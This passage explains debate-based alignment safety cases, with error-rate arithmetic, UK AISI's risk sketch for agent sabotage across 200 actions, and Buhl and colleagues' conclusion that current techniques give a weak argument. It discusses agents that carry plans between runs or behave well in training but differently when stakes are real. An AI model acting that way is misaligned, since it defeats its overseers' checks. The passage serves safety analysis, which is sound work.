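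The developers use the paper only if it passes several debates. If each debate independently misses a serious flaw 10% of the time, all three debates miss it 0.1% of the time. If all three always miss the same flaws, the figure stays at 10%. Requiring three passes also rejects more sound papers. If each debate independently rejects a sound paper 10% of the time, about 27% of sound papers fail at least one of the three.

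For the fourth claim, UK AISI's sketch assumes that every error does as much harm as possible, so the risk depends on how many errors successful sabotage would need. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions and each has an independent 1% chance of being bad. The chance of at least ten bad actions is about 1 in 25,000, but if sabotage needs only one, the chance is 87%.

The first figure depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. An agent with the same average error rate could behave perfectly in nine runs and take 20 bad actions in the tenth. The sketch therefore has to account for how the error rate might vary, and it requires each run to be isolated so that the agent can't carry a plan from one run to the next.

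When a single action can cause a disaster, the fourth claim fails by definition. The third also fails, because retraining comes too late and an agent that behaved well in training may behave differently when the stakes are real. Buhl and colleagues suggest checking many candidate actions before choosing one, which is close to a pre-action debate, but they say this would not completely repair the fourth claim. They conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

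*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. To follow that practice, the furniture maker would ask, before designing the debate, which purchases could ruin it, and might prevent the agents from making them.

A debate can also end with a request for more evidence. *TRACE* describes a hypothetical flood rescue in which a model predicts with high confidence that a route will work, although its own checks show weak support for the prediction. The system holds the plan, sends a drone to look and then approves a different route. Waiting is also risky in a flood, so the designer has to decide in advance how long the system may hold an action and what it should do if the evidence never arrives.
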